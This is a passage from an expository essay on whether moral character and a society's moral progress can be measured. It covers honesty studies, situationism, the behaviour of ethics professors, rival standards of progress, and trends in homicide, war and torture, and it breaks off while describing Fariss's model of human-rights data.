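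Others reanalysed the data and were less pessimistic. J. B. Maller, who had worked on the Inquiry, applied a test Charles Spearman had devised for intelligence. If a single factor explains the correlations among four measures, A, B, C and D, then the A-B correlation times the C-D correlation should equal the A-C correlation times the B-D correlation. Maller found signs of a common factor, which he described as readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later. In *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963), Roger Burton found a general component that accounted for roughly 35% to 43% of the variation in the cheating tests he used.

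That mostly restates the same weak correlations, though it sounds like a refutation. If six tests all correlate with one another at 0.20, their strongest common component will account for a third of the variation, compared with a sixth if they were unrelated. The component also may not be honesty. Many of the tests resembled schoolwork, so it could partly be a wish to please teachers, or ability, since a bright pupil has less to gain from an answer key.

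### One occasion or many

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued against broad traits in general, on the grounds that measures of how people behave in different situations rarely correlate above about 0.30. A long and bitter dispute followed over this view, known as situationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* notes that many psychologists had abandoned it by the 1980s. Philosophers took it up seriously only in the late 1990s.

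The best known of them, John Doris, accepts that people have narrow traits, such as not copying from answer keys. He doubts that many people have broad ones, such as honesty, that hold across very different situations. In his view, differences in circumstances explain more of what people do than differences in character, and a small change of setting can disrupt a steady pattern. Good and bad tendencies can also exist in the same person. Dana's spouse might have filed honest tax returns for 20 years and still have paid the coach.

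Situationists often cite an experiment by Darley and Batson (1973), who sent seminary students past a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, but only 10% of those in a hurry did. Hurrying mattered a great deal, but some hurried students stopped and more than a third of the unhurried ones didn't, so differences in character may also have mattered.

Defenders of traits, including the psychologist William Fleeson, reply that a trait is a tendency that shows up only over many occasions. Fleeson and colleagues had college students report on their own honesty, compassion and fairness over nine days. According to *Moral Character*, the correlations between behaviour at one point in a day and behaviour later that day ranged from 0.35 to 0.74. The correlations between students' average behaviour in one half of the study and their average in the other half ranged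 from 0.66 to 0.97.

Averaging helps because influences specific to one occasion tend to cancel out. If any two tests correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate sets of *k* tests should correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.20 and 16 tests in each set, that is 0.80, so their data are compatible with stable differences between children. But the average of 16 tests would correlate at only 0.40 with any single new test, so a researcher could know quite well how honest a child was in general and still be unsure whether the child would take the coin.

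The very high correlations have two limitations. First, the students were describing themselves, and someone who thinks of himself as kind may report kindness every day whatever he does. A study that used wearable recorders instead of self-reports still found correlations above 0.47 for behaviours such as showing empathy or blaming others. Second, one day of student life is much like the next, while Doris's doubts are about unfamiliar situations and serious temptations. There is strong evidence that people differ in their average moral behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the average predicts a decision like the one to pay the coach.

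### What a moralometer would need

Even a perfectly accurate average for honesty would measure only one virtue. Sun and Schwitzgebel imagine a "moralometer", a device that measures a person's overall goodness, and ask what it would take to build one. Their paper began as pessimistic notes by Schwitzgebel, a philosopher. Sun, a psychologist whose research depends on measuring morality, is still considerably more optimistic than he is, so it is more impressive that they agree as much as they do.

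They set out four conceptual requirements:

1. There are general facts about how good people are.
2. The measure correctly identifies what is morally good and bad.
3. It correctly weighs the different parts of morality against one another.
4. It applies clearly and consistently across people, groups and times.

Sun and Schwitzgebel set aside extreme moral scepticism and relativism, which would rule out the general facts but would also mean that genocide doesn't deserve universal condemnation. They take milder views more seriously. For example, the age of sexual consent is 16 in Cuba and 18 in Turkey, and perhaps neither country is mistaken. How admirable an act is also depends on its details. Giving away an unexpected $100 is usually generous, but it is less admirable if the donor's child needed the money for dental work.

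Agreement doesn't establish what is good, because a society can agree on something and be wrong. Students at two American universities agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98) on which traits are more relevant to morality, but the two groups were rather similar. They put compassion, honesty and fairness near the top and sociability near the bottom. Researchers could rely on an ethical theory instead, but the theories disagree. A strict utilitarian measure would rank a man who is horrible to everyone around him but saves two lives a year through donations above a devoted friend and parent who never gives to charity. Some philosophers would defend that ranking, but most people would think the measure was broken.

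Virtues are hard to weigh against each other, partly because they may have no common unit and partly because morality covers motives as well as acts. Sun and Schwitzgebel compare Justin, who regularly helps others for selfish reasons, with Ryan, who means well but rarely follows through. A researcher who wants a single score has to decide how much weight to give Ryan's intentions.

### Abigail and Chien-Ho

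Sun and Schwitzgebel distinguish flexible measures, which let raters use their own moral standards, from fixed measures, in which researchers set the standards. Asking raters "How moral is Abigail?" on a scale from 0 to 100 is flexible, while adding up her scores on a list of virtues the researchers chose is fixed.

To show what goes wrong with flexible measures, they imagine two judges, Ishtpreet and Barny, who rate Abigail and Chien-Ho. Ishtpreet cares only about compassion and fairness. Barny gives equal weight to those two, respect for authority and purity. Suppose both judges see the two people accurately, as follows:

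| Person | Compassion | Fairness | Respect for authority | Purity | Ishtpreet's total | Barny's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 22 |
| Chien-Ho | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 27 |

Ishtpreet thinks Abigail is the better person and Barny thinks Chien-Ho is, though they agree on every fact about them. If the four virtues count equally, as Sun and Schwitzgebel assume for the sake of the example, Barny is right. Someone who doesn't regard purity or deference as virtues would side with Ishtpreet. Researchers who saw only the overall ratings wouldn't know what the disagreement was about. Averaging over more judges wouldn't solve the problem, because recruiting more people like Barny would raise Chien-Ho's score even if Chien-Ho hadn't changed.

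With a fixed measure, anyone can see what went into the score. But if researchers count the four virtues equally, they have adopted Barny's morality, and Ishtpreet has no reason to accept the result. The same act can also mean different things morally for different people. In one large international study, researchers dropped off "lost" wallets and treated emailing the owner as a sign of honesty. Other researchers objected that in a collectivist culture such as China's, keeping the wallet safe until the owner comes back may be the more relevant sign of integrity. A fixed measure that counted only emails would score people who did this as dishonest.

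Sun and Schwitzgebel conclude that a purely flexible measure can't be defended, and that fixed measures are better but still face daunting problems. That seems right, because critics can at least see a fixed standard and argue with it.

### Four sources of data

Even if everyone agreed on what goodness was, researchers would still need data on how much of it each person had. Sun and Schwitzgebel consider four ways to collect this data.

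Self-report is the cheapest method, and people know more about their own motives than anyone else does. Its main bias is self-flattery. In one study, prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community for kindness, honesty and every other prosocial trait except obeying the law. The bias grows when something depends on the answers. People who took a personality questionnaire as part of a job application scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on fairness than people who took it for research, which puts the average applicant above about 80% of the research group. The bioethics news site BioEdge reports a more direct check, in which professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered 64.3% of the ones that researchers sent while posing as students. Spam filters may explain some of that gap, but probably not all.

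If everyone exaggerated their own goodness equally, their ranking would still be correct. But Sun and Schwitzgebel worry that worse people may exaggerate more and so rank above better ones. For example, someone who knows little about sexism might see none in himself. Sun and Schwitzgebel admit that nobody knows how often this changes the ranking. Wisdom scales may have the same problem, with people who overestimate themselves ranking above wiser people.

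Friends, relatives and colleagues have less at stake than the person being rated, but they see only part of that person's life and usually like them. People also tend to choose informants who think well of them. As a result, informants' reports are on average even more flattering than self-reports. The ideal informant would know the person well and not particularly like them, but such informants are hard to recruit.

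*Moral Character* describes moderate agreement between people's ratings of their own character and ratings by people who know them (informants), and also finds agreement among several informants rating the same person. Some evidence suggests that this agreement reflects more than friends sharing the same low standards. Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, separated what people and their informants agree on from what only one side reports. People who scored higher on the shared part were more respected and gave away more money in a laboratory game.

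Observed behaviour avoids both kinds of flattery, but researchers have to guess at the motive. Many vegetarians, for example, avoid meat mainly for their health. Social scientists often treat keeping money in a game as selfish, yet 47% of online workers in one study gave financial need as their main reason for keeping a bonus instead of donating it. The behaviours that are easiest to observe also tend to be the least informative. Researchers can record whether someone lies about a coin flip in a laboratory. Donating a kidney reveals much more about a person, but hardly anyone does it. Adultery and tax fraud are common enough to be useful, but people hide them, and spying on people to find out would be wrong.

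Biological measures are the hardest to fake but the least useful. Genetic scores account for about 2% of the variation in self-reported callousness and 11% in self-reported empathy. Because these traits are self-reported, the scores are subject to the same bias they were supposed to avoid. They also can't detect moral change, since a criminal who completely reforms has the same genes as before. A large study of brain structure and personality found that structure explained at most about 6% of the variation in any trait, and on average almost none.

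Sun and Schwitzgebel expect scores from any practical moralometer to have at best a small to medium correlation with people's actual goodness. If the correlation were 0.30, the higher scorer in a random pair would be the better person about 60% of the time. That is far too unreliable for choosing a babysitter, but it could be good enough for comparing large groups.

### The ethics professors

Schwitzgebel had already made such a comparison with Joshua Rust, another philosopher. If studying ethics makes people better, professors who specialize in it should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, bring together 18 measures from several years of research. They used library and voting records, sent emails that seemed to come from students, and watched people at conferences. For some of the measures they relied on *The Moral Behavior of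 Ethics Professors* (2014), their survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. These are half of the results:

| Behaviour | Evidence | Ethicists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed books missing or over a year overdue (ethics books against other philosophy books) | Library records | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| Ignored a student's email | Test emails | 38% | 41% |
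| Let the door slam during a talk | Observation | 18% | 24% |
| Left a cup behind after a talk | Observation | 17% | 18% |
| Didn't pay the conference fee | Conference records | 26% | 24% |
| No contact with their mother for over 30 days | Self-report | 10% | 11% |
| Ate meat from a mammal at their last evening meal | Self-report | 37% | 33% |
| Gave less than 3% of income to charity | Self-report | 34% | 58% |
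| Gave at least one suspicious survey answer | Checks on the survey | 56% | 56% |

Only the missing books clearly counted against the ethicists, and students may have taken some of those. Professors from other departments looked much the same on most measures. For instance, they answered 58% of the emails and voted about 1.1 times a year, as often as both groups of philosophers. When Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled their observations, ethicists had broken the relevant norm in 20.8% of cases and other philosophers in 21.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them.

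Colleagues' opinions are fairly consistent with this. For *The Moral Behaviour of Ethicists* (2009), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 277 passers-by at a philosophy conference in 2007. Of those asked to compare ethicists with other philosophers, 35% thought ethicists behaved better, 46% about the same and 19% worse.

Ethicists did hold stricter views. In the survey, 60% of them rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. Yet they were no more consistent than the others in acting on their views. The charity results also show how much the method can matter. Ethicists reported giving more than other philosophers. But when the researchers promised $10 to charity for each completed survey, the response rate rose from 59% to 67% among other philosophers and stayed at 59% among ethicists.

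Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries. The survey again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, although they reported eating less meat. It relied on self-reports, so the original studies are still the better evidence.

The pooled figure is a crude moralometer for groups. It puts forgetting a cup in the same category as not giving blood, and some of the norms are debatable. Schwitzgebel and Rust admit that they chose what was convenient to count. Nobody checked whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or stand up to a bully in their department. The studies also can't show how studying ethics affects people, because those who find it hard to behave well may be drawn to the subject. Still, 18 measures with very different flaws are more convincing than one, and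 a large general improvement in conduct would probably have shown up in at least one of them.

### Smaller targets

People who defend moral measurement usually want to measure specific traits, such as honesty or compassion, rather than overall goodness. Kant thought it was wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, while most utilitarians think you should lie. They disagree about what a good person would do, but they agree on which answer is the lie. Researchers can therefore measure honesty without first settling what a good person would do.

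Scoring honesty alone also requires fewer weights, because a researcher has to weigh only the parts of honesty against one another. The philosopher Christian Miller lists five: telling the truth, not stealing, following fair rules, keeping reasonable promises and not misleading people by leaving things out. If goodness consisted of four virtues with four parts each, a researcher who wanted a total score would have to weigh the parts within each virtue and then the virtues against one another.

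Measuring a single trait, such as honesty, doesn't remove the practical problems. Hartshorne and May's correlations of 0.20 were between different tests of honesty. A questionnaire about honesty also works only if people answer it truthfully.

The Moral Characteristics Questionnaire, by R. Michael Furr and colleagues (2022), is an example of the narrower approach. It has separate self-report scales for compassion, fairness, honesty, loyalty, respect and purity, along with a general morality scale on which respondents apply their own standard. Readers who don't think purity is a virtue can ignore that scale. People can also report on their own motives in a way that observers can't. In a questionnaire by other researchers, people say whether they would steal a million dollars if they knew they would never get caught, which helps separate those who care about fairness from those who fear punishment.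 But the answers are still self-reports, so a high honesty score shows only that someone considers himself honest.

Jennifer Cole Wright, Michael Warren and Nancy Snow propose a more ambitious programme in *Understanding Virtue* (2020). They treat a virtue as a trait that involves noticing when a situation calls for it, having the right thoughts, feelings and motives, and responding appropriately. Researchers would study each of these parts in many situations over time, using several methods. This would improve on counting good deeds because it would distinguish a donor who cares about poverty from one who wants a building named after him. But someone has to judge which response is appropriate. In hard cases that takes practical wisdom, which has no agreed test, so the programme should work best where the right response is fairly obvious.

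Measuring a single behaviour is more modest still. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested whether a philosophy class on the ethics of eating meat would change what students ate, and found that it did. They didn't need to show that the students had become better people, or even more compassionate ones. Readers who think that eating meat is wrong can count the result as a moral improvement, and others can treat it as a change in diet.

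Many schools try to teach virtue and would like to know whether it's working, so they have a practical reason to want a measure that covers more than a single behaviour but less than a whole character. In *Can Virtue Be Measured?* (2014), the philosophers of education Randall Curren and Ben Kotzee argue that educators can assess aspects of virtue without scoring whole persons. A teacher might check, for example, whether pupils notice that a joke has humiliated someone, whether they can explain what was wrong with it, and whether they keep an agreement about sharing equipment.

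A pupil could do well on all three and still be cruel on the bus home, just as many of the children who copied from Hartshorne and May's answer key must have known it was wrong. But if the assessment is used only for teaching, and no prize or place depends on it, a mistake does little harm and the teacher can correct it later. A teacher who learns that a pupil didn't notice the humiliation also knows what to work on, which they couldn't learn from a score of 62 out of 100 for goodness.

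## By what standard could a society's moral progress be measured?

A researcher can see whether a child kept the coin in Hartshorne and May's puzzle box, and nearly everyone agrees that keeping it was dishonest. It's harder to judge whether a whole society has become morally better, because the judges got their idea of "better" from the society they're judging. Historians call an account of the past "Whiggish" if it treats history as a march towards the present. As the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating moral progress* (2021) admits, the idea of moral progress sounds much like that at first (the APA is the American Philosophical Association). Someone with this worry could argue as follows:

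1. To call a change progress, we need a moral standard by which the later state is better than the earlier one.
2. The standard we use is our own.
3. The history we're judging gave us that standard.
4. So any history would look like progress to the people at the end of it.
5. So the fact that our history looks like progress to us is no evidence that it was.

If slaveholders had won all the political battles of the 19th century, their descendants might now feel grateful that civilisation had survived the abolitionists. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) give a milder example in *Moral Progress*. Most Dutch people today would agree that the Netherlands has made moral progress since the 16th century, but it's doubtful that 16th-century Dutch people would.

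If we score each generation's moral beliefs by how far they agree with ours, our own generation automatically gets the highest possible score. Much of the usual evidence for moral progress has a similar problem, since writers on the subject tend to start from changes that almost everyone now approves of. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) reports the complaint that this takes the status quo for granted and may reinforce Eurocentric ideas.

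Step 4 goes too far, though, because conduct can move away from the standards people now hold. Most people today think it's wrong to make animals suffer for little reason. By that standard, the growth of factory farming in the 20th century was a moral decline.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer has two further replies. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he points out that we also judge old science by present science, and few people think this makes scientific progress an illusion. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a bridge built on bad physics may fall down whatever anyone believes, and morality has no equally clear test. His other reply is that present standards grew out of earlier ones. If a society of chess players became poker players overnight, it would be arbitrary for them to look down on chess. It would be less arbitrary if they had changed the rules gradually because the old ones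 worked badly for many of them.

It seems right to measure a society's moral progress by its later standards, provided that people came to them by learning and not because somebody silenced the other side. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), trust judgments about progress more when the judges have good information and must answer to the people affected. One of their examples is a letter by an aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution. She writes lovingly to her daughter, then approves of the authorities torturing a tax protester to death and hanging 13 others from the village beside her family's estate. They think such extreme inequality had left her unable to see her neighbours as suffering people. Their test only partly avoids the circularity of judging progress by our own standards, because the woman would have denied that she had anything to learn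 from villagers.

### Truth, concepts and problems

Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone believes, and that a society progresses as more of its moral beliefs become true. Nobody can check those beliefs against the truth directly, so realists need indirect evidence. Michael Huemer, whose argument Sauer sets out, uses the direction of change over the past 300 years or so, in which many societies have turned against slavery, torture and conquest. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people shed biases and so came closer to the truth. A researcher could count how many societies moved the same way and check whether the least biased people moved first. Sauer objects that people could reason long before 1700, so better reasoning doesn't explain why the change came so late. Liberal values may also have spread because liberal societies are safer and richer,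 whether or not the values are true.

In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) separates progress in belief from progress in practice. Progress in belief means a deeper grasp of moral concepts people already have. For example, people who accept that citizens are equal may come to see that this includes women. Progress in practice means putting that understanding into behaviour or institutions. Measuring progress this way would therefore mean assessing how consistently people apply their own principles, and then how far their conduct and laws follow them.

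Beliefs, behaviour and institutions can change separately. A parliament can ban child labour without enforcing the ban, and many ethics professors think eating meat is wrong but eat it anyway. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* challenges the idea that practices improve simply because people act on an earlier moral insight. Sauer and colleagues likewise describe cases in which people adopted new values only after the change was under way. If this is common, attitude surveys could miss progress that has already begun.

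Kitcher (2022), in *A method for moral progress*, thinks of moral progress as "progress from rather than progress to". A doctor can cure an infection without knowing what perfect health is, and Kitcher thinks a society can likewise overcome a moral problem without knowing what a perfect society would be like. The standard would be the number of problems solved, especially those of people whom others have excluded. But someone has to decide what counts as a problem. Slaveholders, for example, saw runaways as a problem, and better patrols would have solved it. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, his method relies on an ideal conversation that includes everyone's perspective. That rules out counting the patrols as progress, but only by assuming that enslaved people should have a say, which slaveholders denied.

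### Ten kinds of progress and no endpoint

Buchanan and Powell also measure progress from the status quo and not towards an ideal. They borrow a dilemma from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. If our ideal society is much like our own, it probably shares our blind spots. If it is very different, we can't know whether it would work or suit the people living in it. Small improvements are a safer guide, although a society that pursues only those may leave its worst injustices alone. Buchanan and Powell provisionally list ten types of progress:

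| Type of progress | Example |
|---|---|
| Better compliance with valid norms | Fewer murders, because people think killing is wrong |
| Better moral concepts | The concept of sexual harassment |
| Better understanding of the virtues | Honour as integrity, not readiness to fight |
| Better moral motivation | Sympathy for strangers as well as family |
| Better moral reasoning | Dropping arbitrary limits on who has basic rights |
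| Proper demoralisation | Accepting interracial marriage |
| Proper moralisation | Condemning foot-binding |
| Better understanding of moral standing | Recognising that animals' interests count |
| Better understanding of morality itself | Expecting reasons, not just commands |
| Better understanding of justice | Accepting duties to future generations |

The list is a useful warning against measuring moral progress by only one thing. But every row contains "better" or "proper", so nobody can use it without already having a standard. Buchanan and Powell call the change in attitudes to premarital sex proper demoralisation, for example, but a conservative Christian might agree with them about how attitudes have changed and still call the change a decline.

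They also hold that progress in the full sense must involve people's moral capacities, such as reasoning or conscience. When the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to free men across the empire in 212, he may only have wanted more taxpayers and soldiers. If so, his edict was an improvement but not fully moral progress on this view. A researcher applying the view would need evidence of motives as well as outcomes. Sauer thinks the requirement has little point and counts any morally welcome change as progress.

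Sauer's own theory doesn't rely on moral truths that exist independently of people. He argues that cultures change partly through copying and migration, and that people tend to copy or join societies that treat them better. In the Middle Ages, more than 80 cities copied the laws of Magdeburg, under which a father was no longer held responsible for a murder his son committed. Sauer would measure progress by gains in several things people value, including welfare, freedom and fair treatment. What people choose when they're free to leave is useful evidence because it doesn't depend only on the historian's taste. But planters also copied one another's slave plantations, and the people enslaved on them weren't free to leave. So we can't treat the spread of a practice as progress without asking who chose it.

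### Average welfare as a proxy

Philosophers may never agree on what moral progress is, so Evans (2017), in *A Working Definition of Moral Progress*, proposes a measurable proxy that usually accompanies it, a lasting rise in a population's average welfare. Ideally, researchers would measure welfare by combining people's ratings of their lives and feelings with objective measures such as health and education. Evans compares the disagreement about moral progress to the one about pain, in which philosophers dispute whether pain is just a state of the brain but both sides accept anaesthetics.

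The evidence for using happiness as a proxy is that happier people tend to be more generous and helpful. Happier countries have more trust and volunteering, more support for democracy and fewer human rights violations. Evans therefore thinks that people with very different moral theories can accept the proxy. Utilitarians already want happiness, and Aristotelians think that living well and acting well go together. Kant's ethics are harder to reconcile with the proxy because he denied that producing happiness gives an action moral worth. But Kant also judged institutions, and wanted to abolish standing armies. A follower of Kant could accept that happier countries tend to have institutions that respect people more. Evans doesn't expect to convince some people, such as those who think the world would be better without humans.

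Theorists with different moral standards accept happiness as a proxy because happier countries also do well on each theorist's own standard, but this agreement is limited. If researchers have data on human rights, a Kantian has no reason to look at happiness instead. The theories also stop agreeing when a society does well on welfare but badly on justice, or the reverse, which is when people most need a measure.

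Suppose nine-tenths of a population is free and rates its life at 6 out of 10, while the other tenth is enslaved and rates its life at 3. The average is 5.7. The free then force the enslaved to work harder. The free population's rating rises to 6.5 and the enslaved population's falls to 2, which raises the average to 6.05.

Evans answers a version of this objection in which only the richest 1% gain. Extra resources add less and less to the happiness of people who already have plenty, so gains at the top alone will rarely raise a large population's average happiness. But this reply doesn't work when 90% of the population gains. Evans also replies that exploitation is unlikely to raise average welfare in practice, since happier populations have fewer exploitative institutions. That may be true of modern countries, but psychologists began these surveys only in the 1950s, so hardly any of the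 evidence comes from societies that openly practised slavery. Tracking only the worst-off would catch the injustice in my example, but Evans objects that the cut-off would be arbitrary and that gains in the middle wouldn't count.

Welfare can also stay flat while a society improves. Evans notes that racial and gender equality in the United States improved over several decades in which happiness, on some measures, barely changed. Evans therefore proposes using the proxy to find which kinds of institutions tend to accompany moral improvement across many populations, not to judge whether a particular trend is progress or decline. That use is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the United States has become better.

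### The widening circle

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, popularised a different standard in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). It is the size of the circle of beings whose interests people take into account for those beings' own sake. In his view, the circle has grown from family and tribe to nation and then to humanity, and it should also include animals. To measure it, a researcher could list kinds of beings and record which ones the law protects, or ask people how much concern each deserves.

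A wider moral circle isn't always better. Buchanan and Powell give the example of people who believe sacred objects have interests and harm living people as a result. If they stop believing this, their circle shrinks, but they have made progress. Circles can also shrink for bad reasons, as when a government strips a minority of citizenship. A count of the circle's members would show the same kind of decline in both cases. Buchanan and Powell argue that gains in inclusion can erode when life becomes harsh again, or when many people come to believe that it has.

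Abortion is a harder case for Singer's standard, because the two sides disagree about who belongs in the circle. Someone who thinks a fetus is a person will see legal abortion as leaving out millions of people, while someone who doesn't will see a ban as restricting women for the sake of a being that isn't a person. Both could apply the standard sincerely and get opposite results.

Some progress also doesn't involve widening the moral circle. The end of duelling was an improvement, even though the gentlemen who fought duels already recognized each other's full moral standing. The size of the circle also doesn't show how much concern its members get. Many countries have laws against cruelty to pigs but allow farmers to keep them in crowded sheds.

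One way to measure a society's moral progress is by the size of its moral circle, the set of beings it treats as mattering morally. The best argument for this standard is that leaving out a being that matters usually does more harm than including one that doesn't. Buchanan and Powell accept this as a general tendency. A shrinking circle is therefore a good reason to look closer, but researchers still have to find out who was left out and why.

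### Abolition by different measures

Nearly every theory of moral progress treats the abolition of slavery as a clear case, and it is one. But the measures disagree about how much progress there was and when it happened. In the United States, they give roughly these results:

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Institutions | In 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment banned slavery, except as punishment for a crime |
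| Behaviour | Southern states arrested many freed people on minor charges and leased them out as convict labour |
| Beliefs | Many white opponents of slavery still thought Black people inferior |
| Average welfare | Freed people gained, but only after a devastating war |
| Moral circle | Black men gained citizenship and the vote, then Southern states took the vote from most of them |

Counting laws would show a sudden leap in the United States in 1865, while counting forced labourers would show a smaller and less steady gain. In Britain's colonies, too, the law changed faster than people's lives. Under the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, Parliament paid £20 million to slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Most of those people then had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without pay, until 1838.

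Buchanan and Powell would also count the harm done in achieving moral progress. They contrast the American Civil War, in which around 700,000 combatants died, with abolition in the British Empire, which they say involved no bloodshed. That overlooks the hundreds of enslaved people whom the colonial authorities executed after the Jamaican uprising of 1831–32. But they are right that if two countries end up with the same law, the one that got there with less killing did better.

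### Local and overall progress

"The United States ended legal slavery" is a claim about local progress, meaning progress by one society, in one respect, between two dates. It doesn't imply that the United States was a better society overall in 1900 than in 1800, since the country also took a great deal of land from Native Americans in that time. Sauer and colleagues report that many philosophers, including Moody-Adams, think only local claims make sense. An overall claim needs much more evidence and may require weighing gains and losses that have no common measure.

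We can still say a society improved overall if it improved in every respect that matters, just as C ranked below A and B under any weighting of the virtues. But societies almost never improve in every respect over a century. Anyone who says the world is morally better today than in 1900 has to weigh the spread of voting rights against the suffering of farmed animals, or leave the animals out. A list of local gains and losses is less satisfying than a single verdict, but readers can apply their own weights to it.

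### Relativists and sceptics

Cultural relativists deny that there is any standard outside particular cultures. On their view, people in 1800 had one standard and people today have another, and neither is the correct one for comparing the two periods. This view deserves more respect than it often gets, because an index of moral progress can show on its own that a society moved closer to a stated standard, but not that the standard is right.

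Relativism has trouble explaining how a moral reformer could be right. If "wrong" just means "against the accepted norms of one's culture", then someone who condemned slavery where almost everyone accepted it was mistaken by definition. A relativist can answer that slavery violated other norms of the culture, such as those about cruelty or equality. This answer is good, and close to Moody-Adams's view, but it allows a society to be wrong about what its own values require, so people could measure its progress against those values.

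A sceptic who says that nobody knows which moral standards are right can cite progress itself as evidence. If we have made progress, earlier generations were badly wrong about morality but felt sure they were right. We feel sure too, so we may be badly wrong too. Buchanan and Powell accept much of this, which is why they treat their own list as provisional. But they need not conclude that every moral belief is equally doubtful. We're more likely to be wrong about animals or future generations, who can't argue with us, than about slavery.

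Critics of the idea of moral progress often rely on a moral standard themselves. Someone who says talk of moral progress is smug, or hides the crimes of colonialism, thinks those crimes were wrong and that a society that stopped committing them would be better. A philosopher who says factory farming disproves moral progress is also judging the present by a moral standard. Moody-Adams goes further and argues that we can see a moral point in acting only if we believe moral progress is possible. Sauer and colleagues quote her with approval.

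This reply works against critics who condemn the present, but it doesn't prove that their standard or anyone else's is correct, because needing a belief in order to act isn't evidence that it's true. A sceptic who never criticises any society can avoid the reply, but would have to say that bringing back slavery would change a society without making it morally worse.

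## What do records of violence, rights and moral concern show?

The most popular evidence for moral progress is that people kill one another less often than they used to. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), and homicide is the strongest part of it. Kirkland et al. (2022) estimate that violent deaths in Europe fell 10-fold to 50-fold between the Middle Ages and the 20th century. Medieval records are patchy, but even if they showed twice the true number of killings, the fall would still be at least 5-fold.

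Recent worldwide figures are less dramatic. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the homicide rate fell from 7.2 per 100,000 people in 1992 to 6.1 in 2017, and was about 5.8 in 2021. But the number of victims rose from about 396,000 in 1992 to 464,000 in 2017 because the world's population grew. Population growth increases the number of murders even if people are no more violent, so the rate is a better measure of how people behave, while the total is a better measure of how much harm murderers do.

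Even the rate partly reflects things other than behaviour. Surgeons now save many stabbing victims who would have died in 1900. Imprisonment also affects it. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* points out that the American incarceration rate is three to four times what it was in the 1960s. If people became more violent and the courts locked up more of them, the crime rate might not change.

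### Eighty years without a world war

Pinker also argued that war has declined, especially since 1945. Worldwide, battle deaths fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people a year at the height of the Korean War to below 1 in the 2000s, but they have risen since. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in its records, which begin in 1946. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 160,000 people that year, or roughly 2 per 100,000.

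The main objection is that a few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so a few decades without one are weak evidence that anything has changed. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found no visible trend in the number of conflicts over the last 500 years. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, adds that some regions have had long periods of peace before, such as under the Roman Empire.

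If wars on the scale of the two world wars broke out at random, about once a century on average, the chance of seeing none in the 81 years since 1945 would be e^(−0.81), or about 44%. That chance would fall to 5% only after 300 years without such a war. If such wars came every 50 years on average, the chance of none since 1945 would be about 20%, and it would fall to 5% after 150 years.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed wars between states since 1823 and estimated in 2018 that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate once they began.

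This is a good reason not to be confident that the risk of a huge war has fallen, but not a good reason to think it is unchanged. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a later book by Taleb, goes further, claiming that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing. But a record too short to prove a decline is usually too short to rule one out. If the risk in the example had halved in 1945, the chance of 81 years without such a war would be 67% instead of 44%. Those years of peace are therefore about one and a half times as likely if the risk halved, which is weak evidence for Pinker's side. Pinker has also replied that he was describing what had happened, not predicting that it would continue.

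The choice between rates and totals matters even more for war than for murder. Pinker ranks history's worst atrocities by the share of the world's population they killed. The An Lushan rebellion in 8th-century China comes first, with 36 million deaths, and the Second World War comes ninth, with 55 million. However, historians long based the Chinese figure on tax censuses. Cirillo and Taleb note that the apparent drop in population may reflect a shortage of surveyors and tax collectors after the rebellion. If so, the past was less violent than the ranking implies, and violence has declined less since then.

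Counts of the dead also leave out the wounded. Tanisha Fazal argued in *Dead Wrong?* (2014) that military medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died, so falling battle deaths exaggerate the decline of war.

### Stricter monitors

Torture is harder to count than killings, so researchers depend on whoever investigates it. Since the 1970s, Amnesty International and the US State Department have published yearly reports, which scholars turn into scores for each country. Fariss (2014) notes in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that these scores showed no improvement over 35 years, although more countries had become democracies and human rights norms had spread. He argues that governments were behaving better but the monitors had become stricter.

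In *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, Moore quotes the explanation that monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse than they used to. Suppose a government tortured 1,000 people in 1980 and 400 in 2010. If monitors found 20% of the cases in 1980 and 50% in 2010, they would report 200 cases in both years, even though torture had fallen.

To separate practice from reporting, Fariss used a form of item response theory in which a country in a given year takes the place of the test-taker. The model works roughly like this:

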